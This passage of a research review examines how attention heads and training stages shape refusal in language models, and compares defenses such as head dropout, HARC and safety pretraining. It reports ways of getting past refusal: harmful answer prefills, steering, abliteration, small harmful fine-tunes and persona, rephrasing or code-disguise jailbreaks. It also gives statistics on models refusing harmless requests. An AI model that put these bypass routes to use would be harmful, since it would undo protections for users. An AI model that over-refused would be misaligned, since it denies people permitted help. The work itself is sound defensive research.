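Yin and colleagues searched for these heads only in reasoning models, not in the base or instruct models behind them, so their result doesn't show that reasoning training created heads that undo safety training. A head that normally keeps an answer on the topic of the request might already have worked against refusal before reasoning training. Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and one head opposed refusal in all three, so such a head can occur without a specialised reasoning model.

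An exact comparison is difficult because the older models never learned to use the tokens that close the reasoning. Researchers could still give an older model the full text, including the reasoning and the closing tokens, and measure the same heads at the same position. They would need a probe that works in both models. They would also need to run harmless requests as a control, to identify heads that lower the refusal score on any text.

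In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) partly link reasoning models to related instruct models. They located safety heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and combined the heads' outputs into one refusal vector per layer. They then used these vectors to steer two DeepSeek reasoning models from the same families. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each reasoning model answered.

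| Reasoning model | Unmodified | Steered towards refusal | Steered away from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45% | 21% | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59% | 27% | 87% |

The reasoning models can evidently still act on a signal that safety heads produce in related instruct models. This doesn't show that the same heads produce the signal in the reasoning models, because an added vector bypasses them. The experiments that moved refusal directions between base and chat models bypassed the heads in the same way.

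Yang and colleagues also found a different point of failure, with the refusal signal falling at the first generated token, before the reasoning had begun. On another benchmark, forcing the Llama model to begin with the word "Safety" cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 37% to 4%, with no change to its weights. So a reasoning model may retain much of what it needs to refuse but fail to use it after its usual opening. If that is right, a suppression head could be an existing head responding to a new kind of text.

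### What carries over to refusal heads

The sycophancy results apply better to detection heads than to refusal heads. Opinion heads and detection heads both bring information from an earlier part of the prompt to the place where the answer forms. Pretraining favors learning both, because in ordinary text a stated answer is often repeated later and a word like "bomb" affects what is likely to follow. Detection heads might therefore, like opinion heads, already work in the base model and become stronger in post-training.

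The late heads in Chen and colleagues' study retrieve an answer, which a base model must already do to complete a quiz question. Refusal heads have no such close counterpart in base models. Ordinary text contains far fewer examples of someone declining a harmful request, and most base models favour refusal words only weakly. The near-perfect match between late heads before and after post-training is therefore weak evidence about refusal heads, which are more likely to have been strengthened or repurposed.

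Similar behaviours can also rely on different heads. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, only four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the same as when the user stated an opinion. The heads involved in refusing a request for a bomb recipe and in refusing to write an insult might differ as much. So if a head is on the aligned model's list for one set of requests but not on the base model's list for another set, post-training did not necessarily create it.

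The experiment with eight dialogue turns would be a good test for refusal. Researchers could place ordinary conversations without refusals before a harmful request and see whether the base model refuses more often. If it did, they could patch the aligned model's detection and refusal heads in the base model to see which contribute. If it refused more often only after they added a few example refusals, that would suggest that the chat format alone doesn't activate refusal the way it activates cue-following.

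## What does the origin of the heads imply about how shallow refusal training is?

Researchers often call refusal training shallow, but they use the word in at least three ways. Whether evidence from base models supports the claim depends on which meaning they intend. If pretraining already teaches a model to recognise harm, refusal training might add little to what the model already has.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

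Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the rest stays as likely as ever once that token is there.

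Llama-2-7b-chat comes fairly close to this. It normally gave no harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it answered harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57% of the time. Weng and colleagues found a related pattern in six Qwen models that reason before answering. A probe could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs pushed strongly towards refusal words only where the visible answer began.

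Huang and colleagues also call alignment shallow when it depends on a few attention heads. The third meaning of "shallow" comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training makes a small change to abilities the model already has.

| Meaning of "shallow" | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Only the opening of the answer changes | Start the answer harmfully and see whether the model recovers |
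| Few components matter | Disable the most important components and see how fast refusal disappears |
| Training adds little to inherited abilities | Compare the base and aligned models' components and weights |

None of these implies another. Hundreds of heads could all help make "I cannot" the likely opening and have no effect after it, in which case refusal would be shallow in tokens but spread over many components. Or a single head could push towards refusal at every position, so that the model recovers from a harmful opening but stops refusing altogether if that head fails.

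A small change can also affect the model's behaviour well past the start of its answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. For about half of the harmful requests, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Afterwards, supplying a harmful opening led to a harmful answer only 3–5% of the time. Conversely, a huge dataset of refusals that all begin with "I cannot" might change many weights and still affect little beyond the opening.

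### The argument from inheritance

The argument that inherited heads make refusal training shallow has four steps:

1. The base model already recognises harmful requests.
2. Post-training mainly links this recognition to refusal.
3. The link can fail while the recognition remains.
4. Refusal training is therefore shallow.

The 18 pairs of models that Weng and colleagues compared support the first step for attention layers, though not yet for individual heads.

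Qi and colleagues have evidence for the second step. Base Llama-2-7b gave harmful answers to 69% of requests, but to only 2% when its answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". In base Gemma 7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85% to 1%. Base models can evidently continue a refusal, presumably because people who decline a request in ordinary text seldom go on to fulfil it.

But a supplied opening doesn't depend on whether the request is harmful. Base Olmo-3-7B, for example, refused both harmful and harmless requests when its response began with "I'm sorry". If recognising harm and continuing a refusal both come from pretraining, post-training mostly has to make the opening depend on the request. It probably does more than that, because the weight transplants suggest that safety training also changed attention in ways that mattered.

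The third step is well supported for some failures. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions changed the models' internal judgement of harm very little. They also found that steering a model along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing that judgement.

Jailbreaks, which get around refusal through the prompt alone, are more varied. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct just before it answered successful jailbreak prompts. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, as the third step predicts. Prompts that rephrased the request suppressed the harm signal and left the refusal signal intact, and prompts that disguised it as code suppressed both. Weng and colleagues likewise found weak recognition as well as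 weak refusal writing in some jailbreaks.

In the first two types of attack, the harm signal was strong once the model began writing its harmful answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is writing but fails to act on it. However, they measured this signal along a direction computed by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so any harmful answer might score highly even if the direction only tracks the topic.

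### Does a removable link make training shallow?

Even if the first three steps were completely right, the fourth wouldn't follow without some further assumption about what makes training shallow.

The part inherited from pretraining may be very hard to remove. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that later alignment suppresses harmful abilities learned in pretraining without erasing them. If so, the same is probably true of the ability to recognise harm.

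The link itself can also run through many components instead of depending heavily on a few. Nguyen and colleagues found that this varied with both the model and the training objective.

Reusing existing parts is also normal in fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues found it in a model that learned to track objects, and Gupta and colleagues found it in sycophancy. If reuse alone made training shallow, much fine-tuning would count as shallow, including training that produces quite durable skills.

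A narrower version of the argument still holds. If alignment changed the weights only slightly, someone retraining the model needs only a small change to restore the base model's behaviour. But a large change during alignment doesn't guarantee safety, because a smaller one might be enough to produce a different harmful model.

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that such routes exist. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. This is well above the base model's 69% on the same benchmark, so the chat model probably kept its ability to follow instructions and mostly stopped refusing harmful ones, rather than simply reverting to the base model.

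### Training more heads to refuse

Huang and colleagues tested whether training can make refusal depend on more heads. Their method, Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD), randomly switches heads off while the model practises refusing. In each training pass, they multiply the output of every head $h$ by

$$m_h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } \beta \\ 1/(1-\beta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

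With $\beta = 0.5$, each training pass turns off about half the heads and doubles the outputs of the rest, which keeps the expected total the same. If refusal needed four particular heads, all four would be active in only one pass out of 16. The model can therefore lower its training loss by learning to refuse with whichever heads remain active.

Huang and colleagues applied AHD to four models that already refused harmful requests. They trained each model on Qi and colleagues' 256 harmful instructions, paired with the model's own responses. They also trained it on ordinary instructions, without dropout, to preserve its other abilities. The table gives results before and after AHD. The first three columns show the share of harmful answers under three automated jailbreak methods, and the last shows refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

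| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive | General knowledge score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79% → 81% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100% → 1% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 65.0 → 63.8 | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54% → 54% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 69.9 → 70.0 | 15% → 13% |

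Robustness improved greatly, with little loss of knowledge and little increase in over-refusal. The rate of harmful answers also rose much more slowly as Huang and colleagues disabled the top-ranked heads one by one.

It is harder to say how much of this came from dropout, because Huang and colleagues compare each model with its original and report no results for a copy trained on the same data without dropout. Ordinary refusal training can help a lot by itself. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, it cut the average attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43% to 16%, although with different data and attacks.

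The ablation result is better evidence that dropout spread refusal over more heads, since ordinary refusal training does less to encourage this. But a model that refuses more firmly for any reason might keep refusing after more of its heads are ablated. Huang and colleagues' main tests don't include harmful openings, so we don't know whether refusal spread over more heads also reaches further into the answer.

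### Strengthening recognition and refusal together

Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the link directly. Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that the harm and refusal signals both appear whenever a request is harmful. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's internal states and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

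where $m$ is a target level. If $m$ is 0.5 and a prompt gives 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises either signal for being positive. The same rule covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, and other loss terms teach explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original.

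| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average ASR, four attacks | ASR, requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 43% | 35% | 11% |
| Ordinary refusal training, same data | 16% | 46% | 24% |
| HARC | 9% | 29% | 4% |

This experiment compares HARC with ordinary training on the same data, a control that AHD lacks, and HARC does better in all three columns. But the loss also rewards a stronger harm signal, so some of the gain may come from better recognition of harm rather than a stronger link.

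HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, which the model showed little sign of recognising as harmful. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies a signal the model already has, whether from pretraining or instruction tuning. They also found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples could undo HARC, which they attribute to how narrowly it changes the model. So a change can hold up well against clever prompts and still be easy to remove by fine-tuning.

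### Putting safety data into pretraining

Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining text itself. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. They rewrote moderately harmful passages as educational material that explains the risks, and turned the worst passages into articles on ethics and dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request. In a further version, they inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe text.

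Before any instruction tuning, the resulting model had an attack success rate of 11%, compared with 44% for a standard base model. After the same safety tuning, Maini and colleagues report rates near zero for both. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The standard model's rate rose to 38.8%, while that of the model with safety pretraining and tags stayed at about 8%. (They also say that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would put it at about 10% beforehand rather than near zero.)

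So two models can refuse about equally often after post-training and still differ greatly in how long the refusals last. Maini and colleagues repeated the maths test with different pretraining data:

| Pretraining data | ASR after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
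| Ethics articles added | 20.0% |

Leaving out the harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the idea that recognition comes from pretraining, although a five-point difference between two small models isn't much evidence.

The refusal dialogues matter more for the argument from inheritance. They train the base model to refuse during pretraining, so its aligned version could inherit refusal heads as well as detection heads. Refusal lasted longer when pretraining included these dialogues. In this case inheritance goes with deeper safety, because the model may inherit the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, as well as the recognition.

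However, the amount of safety text could also explain the result. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, far more than fine-tuning normally uses. The attack success rate was about 8% when they used the warning tags in pretraining and 30% when they added them only during instruction tuning, but this change probably also affected how many tagged examples the model saw. They didn't examine individual heads in any of these models.

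In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began with safe text only and added safety data from the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. A linear probe on the final layer separated safe from unsafe text best when they added the data from the start. But better separation didn't translate directly into safer answers, since with ordinary text generation the safest base models were those that got the data after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

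The models that got the safety data later were also trained on less of it, so timing and amount changed together. Still, more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. Introducing the data at the beginning worked best with a generation method that avoids continuations likely to produce the warning tag. That method directly uses the model's ability to recognize unsafe text, so better recognition would plausibly help it more.

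### Which gains survive without the refusal direction?

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested how well the Safety Pretraining checkpoints refuse after a direction associated with refusal is removed from their internal states. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, both with the direction intact and with it removed.

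The checkpoint trained on safe and rewritten text initially refused more harmful prompts than the others, but it refused far fewer after the direction was removed. Adding either warning tags or refusal dialogues to its pretraining made this drop smaller, and the checkpoint trained with all of these had the smallest drop. Agnihotri and colleagues infer that a mixture of safety data spreads the relevant signals more widely through the model. That would make refusal deeper in the sense that it depends on more components, though they didn't measure components directly.

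They also conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of their checkpoints tests this, because the ones trained on refusal dialogues were also trained on rewritten text. With only 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the exact order of similar checkpoints may be due to chance.

They may also have removed the wrong direction. Their procedure, as they describe it, may not isolate the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so a model could keep refusing because the direction it lost mattered little to refusal. Qwen-3, which had no safety pretraining of this kind, lost no refusals in their test. The finding that the full mixture lasts best is promising, but it needs a test that first confirms removing the direction affects refusal in each model.

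### What each origin would recommend

If a model inherits its detection heads and learns the link to refusal later, the link is what developers should protect. Qi and colleagues did this with a fine-tuning method that limits changes to the first few tokens. It multiplies the training signal for the token at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{current}}(y_t)}\right)$$

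where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly the method protects that position. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1. With Qi and colleagues' settings, the weight falls to 0.18 for the first token and to 0.0002 for the next four, but only to 0.77 after that. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful examples then gave an attack success rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This protects models that customers fine-tune through a company's own service, but not models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

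Developers could also use the inherited signal while the model is running. Weng and colleagues compute a recognition score from attention and a refusal score from the MLPs before the answer begins, and use both to decide when to add a safety reminder to the prompt. Across eight models, this produced fewer total errors (harmful answers and needless refusals) than using either score alone or always adding one of the fixed reminders they tried. The method depends on the model still having the recognition signal, so it suits inherited or strengthened detection heads best.

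A repurposed head needs a different precaution, because ordinary fine-tuning could shift it back towards its earlier function or change the later layers that turn its output into a refusal. Developers should test refusal again after fine-tuning on harmless data, as Maini and colleagues did with maths. Spreading refusal over more heads, as AHD aims to do, would also make the model less dependent on any one of them.

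The case for putting safety data into pretraining is stronger if post-training creates the detection heads, because a model could then lose its ability to recognise harm along with its refusal. The case is also stronger for harms that a base model barely recognises, because strengthening the link between recognition and refusal can't help much with those.
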